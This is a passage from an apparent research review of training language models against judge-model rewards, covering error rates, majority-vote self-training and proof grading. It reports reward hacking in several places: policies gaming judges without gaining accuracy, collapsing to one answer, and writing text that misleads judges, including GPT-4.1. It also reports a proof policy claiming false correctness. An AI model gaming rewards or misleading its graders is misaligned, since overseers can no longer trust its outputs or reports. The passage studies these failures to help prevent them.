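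The version with the weak tests earned 8.4 points more reward in training but did only 0.2 points worse on new problems, with an upper bound of 0.75 points. The share of false positives among its rewarded programs didn't grow, even in a longer run of 800 steps. Two other model families gave similar results.

About half of the false positives were wrong programs. The rest failed the stricter tests for other reasons, such as faults in those tests. The wrong programs had no common trick. All 55 in their largest cluster were different, and the untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake. A policy can learn one word that works on every question, but a bug that gets past the tests on one problem usually doesn't help on the next.

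The models were small and the runs fairly short, so a stronger policy might still find an exploit that works across problems. Even so, the result shows that a high rate of systematic errors does not always do much damage.

Wrong answer keys seem to fall between random and systematic errors. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that replaced correct reference answers with the model's own wrong answers. Average accuracy on mathematics fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. The policy couldn't exploit these errors with a general trick, but longer training wouldn't have removed them.

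### Are errors within a group independent?

GRPO averages over several answers to the same question, which should reduce the effect of any single error if the errors are independent. Xin (2026) tested whether they are in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, using programs that check mathematical answers by fixed rules. A small Qwen model answered nearly 25,000 questions eight times each. The correlation between checking errors on two answers to the same question was 0.53. Eight answers are therefore worth only 1.7 independent ones, by the formula used earlier for panels of judges (8 ÷ (1 + 7 × 0.53)).

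Part of the reason may be that answers to the same question tend to have the same form. The correlation was almost zero for answers with units but 0.69 for answers with square roots. If a checker misreads square roots, it may reject every right answer in the group. Differences in difficulty could also produce some of the correlation, and Xin didn't separate the two explanations.

Errors that are perfectly correlated within a group can do less damage than independent errors, as Plesner and colleagues found when they reversed the rewards for whole groups. But they redrew the errors at random, so a question with reversed rewards usually had correct ones the next time. A checker that misreads square roots will make the same mistake every time it sees the same question, and sampling 64 answers instead of eight won't help.

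The equation for $p$ applies to each question separately, so a judge can have a good average J even if training makes the policy worse at some questions. For example, a judge with a J of 0.8 on three quarters of the questions and −0.4 on the rest has an average J of 0.5, but the policy will get worse at that last quarter unless what it learns from the other questions carries over.

### Which errors LLM judges are likely to make

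Some of a judge model's errors are random, and averaging several grades for each answer, as Yuan and colleagues did, reduces them. Averaging doesn't reduce systematic preferences, such as those for long answers, citations or a confident tone, and a policy can easily learn to produce all three.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that judge models err mostly by accepting wrong answers, which is the more dangerous error. On one set of mathematics problems, a judge model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, a J of 0.50. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones. One exception is AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones, although the wrong answers in that test were artificial.

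These rates come from fixed sets of answers, and a judge's errors are likely to change as the policy improves. In the experiments by Zhou, Xu and colleagues, one judge caught only 17% of a strong model's mistakes, so J would be above zero only if the judge accepted more than 83% of right answers. Gupta and Joshi also cite results by difficulty from the same study, in which the judge rejected 0.6% of right answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% of those to the hardest quarter.

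For abstract reasoning, J may be negative from the start, because judges in that study did worse than chance on hard reasoning questions written in ordinary language. If judges also did worse than chance on the policy's own answers, training would make the policy worse even if all the errors were random.

It is harder to say how far a policy would learn to exploit a judge of abstract arguments. Like the bugs in Zhang's study, a subtle fallacy that fools the judge in one argument may be useless in the next. But confident wording can make almost any argument look stronger, so a policy could use it everywhere. The J equation predicts the effect of random errors under GRPO, but Gupta and Joshi point out that no existing theory does the same for exploitable ones. The experimental evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 training studies in their survey used a Qwen model. They recommend measuring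 both error rates on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training, because measuring only at the start would miss a change like the one in the worked example.

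## What happens when a model is trained to please a judge

When researchers deliberately add errors to a reward, they know what the policy might exploit. They don't know in advance which mistakes a real judge model will make, or whether the policy will learn to exploit them. To find out, they train a policy against the judge and then grade the policy's answers by another method.

### Reward hacking and overoptimisation

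*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines reward hacking more precisely by treating a judge's score as a sum of three parts:

$$\text{score} = \text{true quality} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

A judge's score reflects both an answer's true quality and the judge's bias, such as a preference for long or flattering answers. Training can raise the average score through either one. Reward hacking happens when the part of the score due to bias grows while true quality stays flat or falls. Researchers can't tell from the score alone which part is growing, so they need a second measure.

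In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used one reward model as a stand-in for true human preferences. They trained other reward models on its labels, then optimised policies against these models. The policies' scores from these models kept rising, while their scores from the stand-in rose at first and then fell. Researchers call this pattern *overoptimisation*.

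### More approval with the same accuracy

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on its own verdicts about school-level word problems. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and judged them without seeing the correct answers. Zhou then trained it with direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of one accepted and one rejected answer, using the correct answers only for evaluation.

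The policy also had to answer in a fixed format without reasoning at length. This kept its accuracy at about 20%, although it could solve most such problems when allowed to reason.

On 1,319 test questions, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, averaged over three runs, while accuracy went from 21% to 20%. A frozen copy of the original judge also accepted more of the policy's wrong answers (89%, up from 65%, on a subset of 128 questions), so the judge hadn't simply become more lenient. The wrong answers that the judge accepted were shorter than before and neatly laid out, but their arithmetic was wrong.

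As a control, Zhou repeated the training with exact-match rewards in place of the judge's verdicts. The gap between the judge's pass rate and the true accuracy barely changed, and accuracy rose by about 3 points. So the judge's verdicts caused the inflation, rather than DPO itself. The control also shows that accuracy had little room to improve in this set-up, even with perfect rewards.

### How large the gap can get

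Zhou calls the pass rate minus the accuracy the *judge-truth gap*. If $a$ is the policy's accuracy, and TPR and FPR are the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates, then

$$\text{gap} = (1-a)\,\text{FPR} - a\,(1-\text{TPR})$$

The first term counts wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the second counts right answers that it rejects. Before training, accuracy was 0.21, the FPR was 0.65 and the TPR was 0.96, which gives a gap of 0.51.

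No judge can have an FPR above 1, so the gap can't be more than $1-a$. Training came close to this limit, which is the more interesting result.

| Policy and task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no reasoning | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points |
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points |
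| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points |

The first three rows cover school-level mathematics. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the judge accepted fewer answers than were correct.

The gap in the third row is small because the policy made few mistakes, not because the judge was good. The judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers. This suggests that training with a judge is riskiest on questions the policy usually gets wrong, which for many models would include hard abstract ones.

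A programming test provides some evidence that Zhou did not create the problem by suppressing the policy's reasoning. In this test, a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, could reason freely. It was right about 30% of the time, but when it judged its own programs before any training, its pass rate was 27.5 points too high. Zhou then picked the judge's favourite out of 16 programs for each problem, which optimises against the judge without training. The gap between the judge's pass rate and the unit-test pass rate grew from 20 points with one program to 59 points with 16, while the share of chosen programs that passed the unit tests barely changed (27% to 29%).

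Training doesn't always inflate the judge's scores. When Zhou repeated the main experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three runs and didn't rise in the other two. Accuracy stayed flat in all five.

### Do other judges catch the mistakes?

A policy might learn to exploit a quirk of one judge that other judges don't share. Zhou tested this by asking other models to grade the same answers. These figures come from one of the three runs:

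| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training | J before | J after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used in training) | 65% | 91% | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Panel of the first three | 44% | 55% | 0.31 | 0.09 |

The panel accepted an answer only if all three members did, but it was hardly stricter than Llama alone. After training, it accepted an average of 65% of the wrong answers across all three runs. The judges' errors were correlated, as with other panels of language models.

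Using the panel's verdict as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%. Qwen3-14B, which had no part in the training, accepted 85% of wrong answers, up from 56%. A policy that has to satisfy several judges at once may learn to make the mistakes that most judges miss.

### Making the judge answer first

Zhou also tried to fix the judge, first by telling it to solve the problem itself and reject the answer when uncertain. It still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Zhou then made the judge write down its own final answer, with the policy's answer still in view, and accept the policy's answer only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, or about one wrong answer in this sample.

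This rule turns judging into solving. If the judge works independently, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so

$$\text{FPR} \le 1 - \text{the judge's own accuracy}$$

where the accuracy is measured on the questions that the policy got wrong. The judge's accuracy was 93%, so an independent judge would accept at most 7% of the wrong answers. The 71.9% above is strong evidence that the judge wasn't solving the problems independently, even though its instructions told it to.

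The remedy also prevented the hacking when it was used as a training reward. In this version the judge never saw the policy's answer, and across three runs it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. But the policy's accuracy stayed flat.

It is unclear how much this would help in ordinary self-training. The same model was right about 20% of the time as a policy and 93% as a judge, presumably because only the policy had to answer without reasoning. If both could reason, the judge would struggle with many of the same questions as the policy and might give the same wrong answers. On the programming test, having the judge answer first reduced the gap from 38 to 23 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but increased it from 59 to 64 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, which couldn't solve most of the problems.

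Part of the benefit may come from giving the judge more room to reason. In the Gemma experiments, the judge could write up to 2,048 tokens (short pieces of text) when it solved the problem first, but only 256 when it judged in the usual way.

The remedy also requires final answers that a program can compare, such as numbers. Matching doesn't work for essays, because two good ones may have almost nothing in common. Zhou suggests that a judge could commit to a rubric or a set of tests instead, but hasn't tried this.

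### Rewarding agreement

A model can also reward itself without writing a judgment. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer each mathematics problem 32 times and rewarded every answer that matched the most common one. They trained it separately on three problem sets and tested it on other competition problems.

At its best, the model was about twice as accurate as before training. On two of the three sets, its peak accuracy matched the best result of training with the correct answers. On the third and hardest set, DAPO, accuracy rose just as quickly at first and reached about three quarters of the eventual level from training with correct answers, then fell sharply after roughly 400 to 600 steps. Accuracy also collapsed on one of the easier sets when training continued past two passes through the problems.

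The reward jumped just as accuracy collapsed. By then the model was writing nearly random text, followed by the same final answer to almost every question.

This happens because the reward only compares the model's answers with each other. Suppose 12 of the 32 answers to a problem are correct and therefore the same, and the other 20 are all different. The average reward is 12 ÷ 32, or 0.375. The model could raise it to 1 by learning to solve the problem every time, or by answering "0" every time, which works for every other problem too. If the problems are hard enough, the model may learn to give the same answer every time before it learns to solve them. *Co-rewarding* (2025) gives an example from a similar experiment in which the model reasoned correctly but still gave 0 as its final answer.

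Majority voting can also fail on a single question, because it rewards the model's most common answer even when that answer is wrong. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training on such a question pushes the probability of the wrong answer towards 100%.

In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) suggest that majority voting works because training combines many questions into one update. In one batch, the majority was wrong on 76 of 256 questions, but they estimate that the combined update still made right answers more likely on 82% of those 76. A question's own reward accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question, and the rest came from the other questions in the batch.

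The wrong votes did little harm because they pushed the model in unrelated directions and largely cancelled out. Wilson and colleagues tested this by measuring how closely the model's updates matched those from correct labels, on a scale from 1 (same direction) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (opposite). When they reversed 20% of the correct rewards at random, the score stayed at about 1. When they instead chose which rewards to reverse by a rule based on answer length, the score fell to 0.29 at 20% and −0.13 at 31%. The effect again depended on whether the errors were random or systematic, but here across questions.

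Their theory explains the early success better than the later collapse. They trained only one model and reported results after 20 steps, when correct labels had already produced larger gains than voting. On 500 mathematics problems, the accuracy of the model's majority answer rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with voting and to 84.5% with correct labels.

Performance usually deteriorates in longer experiments. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared several rewards based on a model's confidence or its agreement with itself. Performance rose and then fell with all of them, and the timing depended more on the starting model than on the training settings. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), only one tested model, which specialised in mathematics, stayed stable under prolonged training with majority votes.

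Very small training sets are an exception. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on just 30 problems, it soon gave the same answer whenever it saw a given problem. All the rewards were then equal, so training stopped changing the model before it could collapse.

### When the policy fools the second judge too

Most requests to a chatbot have no final answer to vote on. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied such requests in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using an updated version of the 2022 overoptimisation experiment. They used scores from 0 to 9, given by OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, as a stand-in for true quality. They trained smaller Qwen3 models as judges to predict these scores, some by reasoning first and others by scoring immediately. They then trained three small policies against each judge and had gpt-oss-120b grade the policies'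 answers to 1,000 new requests.

The 2022 pattern returned with judges that didn't reason. Most policies eventually got the maximum score from the judge they trained against, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose and then fell. A larger judge allowed a higher peak and delayed the fall, but didn't prevent the fall.

With reasoning judges, the scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising too. A judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed set of answers didn't predict how much those scores would rise. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly less (0.86, where 1 is perfect) than the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge did (0.88), but gpt-oss-120b gave much higher scores to the models trained with the reasoning judge.

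The researchers then inspected 100 answers from the policy based on Llama-3.1-8B. It had largely stopped doing what users asked and instead consistently wrote text that misled the judge about whether its reply was appropriate.

The misleading text also worked on a judge outside the experiment. Arena-Hard is a public test in which, by default, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with a baseline model's. On its creative-writing questions, the Llama policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time and ranked above Gemini 2.5. Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions for gpt-oss-120b several times so that it would detect the pattern, but none of these attempts worked.

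The reasoning judges had this advantage only when the researchers trained them on gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning. Without that training, the policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b stayed low. One possible explanation is that the successful judges had become close copies of gpt-oss-120b and shared its weaknesses, so a policy that could mislead them could also mislead gpt-oss-120b. The other two policies did less well on Arena-Hard, so it is less clear how much they relied on misleading text.

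The result complicates any experiment that uses a stronger model to measure true quality. If the stronger model's scores fall, the policy is probably hacking the reward, but if they rise, the policy may have either improved or learned to fool both models.

### What the judge doesn't score

Training can also damage abilities that the judge doesn't evaluate. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti et al., 2026) describes a model that the Indian company Gnani.AI built for English and eight Indian languages. In an unreleased experiment, the researchers trained it against a judge that compared pairs of answers for helpfulness.

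The training improved the model's scores on tests with known answers, where pleasing a judge doesn't help. The model gained 13.2 points in programming, 8.8 points on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and 5.8 points on graduate-level science questions. This is good evidence that judged rewards can improve reasoning.

Other abilities got much worse. On tests that ask for a short answer copied from a passage, scores fell by 24 to 38 points, mostly because the model now put the right words in a full sentence. The decline in translation was more serious. When the model translated into English, the share of its outputs in the right script fell from 98.6% to 24.5%, and it often copied the original text. The reward included a term for using a consistent script, but this evidently didn't cover translation.

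The judge also never saw the model's reasoning, only its answers. When the length of the reasoning began to drift, the developers added a bonus for the shortest reasoning. The bonus cut the average length from 6,020 characters to zero, but the problem didn't show in the judge's scores, which improved. The developers then tried rewarding reasoning close to a target length, but the reasoning still became 60% shorter, and the model lost more than 25 points on competition mathematics. They finally penalised only reasoning above a generous limit.

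Raj and colleagues repaired most of the damage by *distillation*, which means training one model to imitate another's probabilities. They trained the model to imitate its own earlier version, from before the judged training. This recovered 81% of the losses on the six affected tests and kept about three quarters of the gains in programming and mathematics, though some other scores fell by a few points.

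The developers also tried replacing the judge with checkable rewards on 30% of the questions. Many of these questions were too easy or too hard, so the model got all 16 answers right or all 16 wrong, which gives no training signal. After the system discarded those groups of answers, only about 20% of the training signal came from checkable rewards. The developers stopped after 30 steps, so the attempt is weak evidence about whether a better choice of questions would work.

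Checkable rewards can cause the same kind of damage. The company used only checkable rewards to train the version it did release, and the share of passage questions in Indian languages that the model answered in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%. None of the rewards required the model to answer in the language of the question.

### Would limits on drift be enough?

Drift penalties, an ordinary precaution against training too hard, didn't prevent these failures in two studies. Shafayat and colleagues used a small penalty, and the model still collapsed. Liu and colleagues added one to their training with judges that didn't reason, and it didn't prevent the hacking. A large enough penalty would prevent exploitation, but only by keeping the policy from changing, which would also keep it from learning.

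Limiting the reward worked better than limiting the policy. Shafayat and colleagues collected the starting model's majority answers once and used them as fixed labels, so answering "0" to everything would earn almost no reward. Training stayed stable and reached about the same accuracy as with fresh votes, which are retaken as the model changes. However, fixed labels don't improve with the model, and Wilson and colleagues found that they push the model in the right direction much more weakly than fresh votes.

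Training on only the easiest third of DAPO also helped. It prevented the collapse over three passes and did about as well as training on all of DAPO with correct answers. This worked even when the researchers picked the easy problems by how often the model's answers agreed with each other, which needs no labels. So the reply is at least partly right for mathematics.

### Would a stronger judge be enough?

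Stronger judges helped in these experiments. Qwen3-14B caught more of the trained policy's mistakes than Qwen3-4B did, and larger judges delayed the fall in Liu's experiment. But Qwen3-14B still accepted 77% of the wrong answers, and an 8-billion-parameter policy misled GPT-4.1.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers also doesn't reliably predict how well it will hold up in training. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small policy on mathematics against seven judges. The judges could see the correct answer, but some still accepted certain replies with no real solution. The policy almost never wrote such replies on its own, so the researchers first taught it to produce 14 kinds of them occasionally.

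They predicted that the policy would first exploit the kind with the highest *exposure*, which is how often the policy produces it multiplied by how often the judge accepts it. If a policy writes one kind in 2% of its answers and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, that kind earns a reward in 1.2% of all answers. A kind that appears in 1% of answers and always passes earns a reward in only 1%, so the policy should exploit the first kind sooner. The prediction was right in all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred. Predictions based only on what the judge accepted were right in 6 of them.

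The more accurate of two related judges was more vulnerable to exploitation. It graded 97.9% of ordinary answers correctly, compared with 93.3% for the other judge, but the policy exploited it in all three runs on hard problems and exploited the other in only one.

The model exploited the judge only on hard problems. Few answers to those problems pass, so GRPO gave each accepted reply that contained no solution about 2.6 times the advantage it would have had on easy problems.

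Newer judges close some of these gaps. Qwen3.6-35B accepted one of the empty replies on 85% of problems, while the later Qwen3.8-27B accepted each of them on at most 1.5%. But these are crude flaws, and subtle errors in an argument are harder to rule out. Developers also can't use a much stronger judge to train the strongest models, because none exists.

### Would early stopping be enough?

Early stopping has the best evidence in its favour. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of the DAPO problems, along with their correct answers, and stopped training when accuracy on those problems peaked. Accuracy on all the other tests peaked at nearly the same step, so this small sample was enough to keep almost all the gains. But stopping early doesn't raise the peak, and on DAPO, training with correct answers eventually did better.

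Stopping early would have helped less in the other experiments. In Zhou's experiment, accuracy never rose, so there was no peak to stop at. Raj and colleagues used a version of their model saved after only 20 steps of judged training, and it had already lost the abilities described above.

Early stopping also depends on a measure that the policy hasn't learned to exploit. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, a developer watching the scores from gpt-oss-120b would have stopped training against the weaker judges at about the right time. With the reasoning judges, those scores kept rising as the policy learned to mislead, so the developer would have continued training. In mathematics, a small set of correct answers solves this problem. For an essay or a philosophical argument, the developer would need people to read the policy's answers, which is how Liu and colleagues discovered what their policy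 was doing.

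## Grading mathematical proofs written in ordinary language

Mathematical proofs offer the clearest test of whether models can judge abstract reasoning, because a proof is either valid or not. When graders disagree, experts can usually settle the question, or a program can check a formal version of the proof. But grading a proof written in ordinary language still takes judgement, because all such proofs leave out some steps, and the grader has to decide whether a missing step is routine or hides a mistake.

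### A flawed proof that reads well

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, collected 888 model-written proofs of undergraduate and doctoral-level problems, and had experts mark the errors. One proof tries to show that, of all smooth closed curves around a given area, the circle has the shortest perimeter. In outline, it goes like this:

1. Take a curve with the shortest perimeter for its area. No small change that preserves the area can make it shorter.
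2. By calculus, such a curve must bend by the same amount everywhere.
3. The only closed curve that does this is a circle.
4. So the circle has the shortest perimeter.

The conclusion is true, but the proof never shows that a shortest curve exists. The same reasoning would "prove" that 1 is the largest positive whole number, because every whole number above 1 is smaller than its own square and so cannot be the largest, which leaves only 1.

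The experts called the gap in step 4 a *fatal error*, meaning it breaks the whole argument. They also found a *recoverable error* in step 2, where the full proof mixes up two sign conventions. This doesn't affect the conclusion, because the curve bends equally everywhere under either convention.

A grader has to notice the gap and then decide how much it matters. A writer could fill it by citing a known theorem, so a lenient grader might let it pass. In competitions, the grader also has to award partial credit. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) marks each problem out of 7, and this proof might deserve some points for its first three steps. A judge model could also correctly reject the proof, but only because of the sign slip rather than the gap.

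### How well models grade now

Kong and colleagues asked 11 models to grade the proofs without a reference solution. The table shows some of their results, converted to the rates used earlier.

| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 26.7% | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 29.4% | 0.49 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 51.0% | 0.43 |
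| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 62.1% | 0.34 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 61.3% | 0.34 |

These proofs are harder to grade than average, because the researchers kept the ones on which a smaller model's verdicts varied. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, and in 94 of those cases it was too strict, for example by treating a conventional omission as a mistake. It also often rejected flawed proofs for the wrong reasons. Its score on flawed proofs fell from 73 to 55 out of 100 when the researchers also graded whether it had found the errors the experts found.

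In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Two experts graded the resulting 48 flawed or partly flawed solutions from 0 to 7. The researchers measured agreement with a version of kappa that penalises larger disagreements more heavily, counting a two-point difference four times as much as a one-point difference.

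The two experts' agreement was 0.76. The models scored below 0.70 even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and the best score without either was 0.53. Some models also gave much higher grades than others. Kimi-K2.5's grades were on average 2.2 points too high, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash's were 0.6 points too low. A uniform bias does no harm under GRPO, but both models still have a typical error of about two points after subtracting their average bias.

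*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. The AI judges saw a reference solution and only had to decide whether a proof deserved at least 6 points out of 7. On 200 proofs, gpt-oss-120b agreed with human graders 87.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 agreed 85.5% of the time. A judge that gave every proof a failing grade would have agreed 71.5% of the time. Grading all 200 proofs cost $0.32 with gpt-oss-120b and $32 with Opus. The lead of gpt-oss-120b disappeared when Grayzel averaged four runs, which left the two models about equally accurate.

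Grayzel then had three cheap judges vote on 1,000 proofs. When a proof needed all three votes to pass, the panel accepted 78% of the proofs that people had passed and 6.8% of those that people had failed. When it needed only two votes, the panel accepted 91% and 16%, respectively. The majority vote had a slightly higher J (0.75 against 0.71) but let through more than twice as many flawed proofs.

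If the three judges' mistakes had been independent, all three would have accepted only about 0.5% of the failed proofs. The scoring scale explains part of the difference between this and the actual rate. The judges could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7, and 32 of the 45 failed proofs they all accepted had received 4 or 5 from a person. Other disagreements were hard to settle. GPT-5.5 re-graded 40 disputed proofs without seeing the earlier grades, agreeing with the human on 22 and with the judges on 18. Its decision often depended on a convention, such as whether a competitor may cite a classical theorem without proving it.

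### Why the studies disagree

The biggest difference is probably the reference solution. gpt-oss-120b accepted 18% of the failed proofs in Grayzel's full set when it had a reference solution, and 61% of the flawed proofs in *AdvancedMathBench* when it didn't, although the latter were also harder to grade. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on olympiad proofs without reference solutions and found that small models were up to about 10 points less accurate than the best ones. Grayzel found no such gap, and suggests that the reference solution saves the judge some of the work.

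A judge's measured agreement with human graders depends on the scale too. A judge that gives 6 to a proof worth 7 is off by one point on a seven-point scale but correct on a pass-fail test. The errors that Ospanov and colleagues planted may be harder to spot than natural ones, since the rest of the solution is correct. Their results come from only 48 solutions to six problems, so the exact ranking of models is uncertain.

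Naik and colleagues found that judges sometimes missed errors by repeating the flawed step and accepting it. In other cases, the judge supplied a missing argument itself and passed the proof as if the argument had been there. One of the researchers' most useful prompts made use of this tendency by asking the judge to repair the proof, then fail it if the repair was substantial. They combined several such prompts, running the judge 12 times per proof and requiring eight passes. This raised small models' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on valid and flawed proofs) by up to 9.1 points.

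### Training a better grader

The wording of the prompt can greatly change which proofs a model accepts. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin et al., 2025) tested Qwen3-30B with several grading prompts. With a general prompt, the model accepted nearly every valid proof, but only 18% of the proofs it accepted were valid. With a stricter prompt, it still accepted 87% of the valid proofs, and 58% of the proofs it accepted were valid.

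Mahdavi and colleagues then trained the judge by reinforcement learning on about 3,000 proofs with human labels. After training, the different prompts gave similar results, and with one of them the share of accepted proofs that were valid rose from 23% to 54%. But the judge may not have become better at mathematics. On a test using solutions to 19 problems with numerical answers, half of them correct, the share of accepted solutions with the right answer went from 60% to 63%, a difference within the noise. The judge also accepted only 17% of the solutions with right answers, down from 67%, so its J on this test fell from about 0.23 to 0.07. Some of those rejections may have been fair, because a solution can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. The researchers suspect that the judge had mostly learned to notice problems of style, such as missing justifications.

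A judge can learn such shortcuts because they often work. On one set of human-graded proofs, the researchers tried a rule that marked a proof wrong if the problem mentioned a triangle. Otherwise, the rule marked the proof right if it contained a dividing line of three hyphens and wrong if it didn't. This rule was 65% accurate, better than GPT-4.1. It worked because models often got geometry wrong, and the models that wrote the most correct proofs often used dividing lines.

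### DeepSeekMath-V2

DeepSeek tried to solve this problem by grading the grader's reasons. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, started with 17,503 competition problems. A model wrote proofs, and experts scored a sample of them 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor errors, or 0 for fatally flawed. The researchers then trained a judge, which they call the verifier, to list a proof's errors and give it a score. It didn't see a reference solution. If $s$ is the expert's score and $s'$ is the verifier's, the reward was

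$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

Under this reward, a verifier that correctly gives a proof 0 earns full marks even if it invented every error it lists. Experts therefore also graded the verifier's criticisms, and the researchers used these grades to train a *meta-verifier*, which checks whether the reported errors exist and justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade so that inventing errors would reduce the reward.

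The average grade for the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier gave these grades after the verifier had been trained to earn high grades from it, so part of the rise could be reward hacking. Kong and colleagues provide some separate evidence that the idea works. They trained one judge only on its verdicts and another on its reasons too, then compared both judges' verdicts with those of experts. Rewarding the reasons raised the share of flawed proofs that the judge rejected from 67% to 72%, and it accepted about as many valid ones. The test had only 94 proofs, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

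Shao and colleagues next trained a policy to write proofs, with the verifier's score as the reward. The policy tended to claim that its proofs were correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. They therefore asked it to grade its own proof as well, and changed the reward to

$$R = 0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{self}}$$

Here $R_{\text{proof}}$ is the verifier's score for the proof. $R_{\text{self}}$ depends on how closely the policy's own score matches the verifier's, multiplied by the meta-verifier's grade for the self-assessment. If that grade is perfect and the format is correct, the rewards are:

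| Verifier's score | Policy's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A policy earns a higher reward for admitting that it hasn't solved a problem than for claiming that it has, and a higher one still for finding and fixing the flaw before it answers. But the reward measures honesty only by agreement with the verifier's assessment. If the verifier misses a flaw, the policy gets 0.76 for reporting it and 1 for claiming the proof is perfect.

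As the policy improved, its errors became harder to find, so the verifier needed new training examples. The researchers had the verifier analyse each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked the errors it reported. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score held up, the proof received that score. If no reported error held up, it received 1. The researchers sent unclear cases to experts or discarded them. This replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgement. But if every analysis misses an error, the proof is labelled correct and the next verifier learns to accept the error.

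For the final test, the model wrote 64 proofs of each problem, analysed each one 64 times and refined the best for up to 16 rounds. Experts then graded the top-scoring proofs. The model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Because people did the final grading, this is strong evidence that a model can use its own judgements to write much better proofs. The results don't show how much of the success came from training and how much from the long search.

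### Later systems

Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *QED-Nano*, used a similar approach on a model with only 4 billion parameters. The model first learned to imitate proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, then trained on grades from the small model gpt-oss-20b, which followed a marking scheme for each problem. Training on these grades raised its score on one set of proofs from 33% to 45%, but left its score on another almost unchanged (39.5% to 40.0%). Its accuracy on problems with checkable answers also rose from 57.5% to 67.5%, though it had trained only on proofs, and this gain is hard to explain by reward hacking.

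Gemini 3 Pro graded the proofs in these tests, so an experienced evaluator read a sample to check whether the trained model had learned to fool Gemini. The evaluator agreed with most of the grades and found no clear reward hacking. One proof received far too many points for a long calculation that contained an algebraic error, but other models had often tried the same approach.

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's system for the 2026 IMO, which used DeepSeek's reward without the term that rewards honest self-assessment. The system worked entirely in ordinary language and scored 30 points out of 42, one above the gold-medal cutoff. The official graders gave it full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two.

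The system's own judges had estimated a total of about 32 points. After the competition, a separate jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 gave about the same estimate. Both panels gave too much credit to the two weak proofs, so using judges from other companies didn't reveal the mistake.

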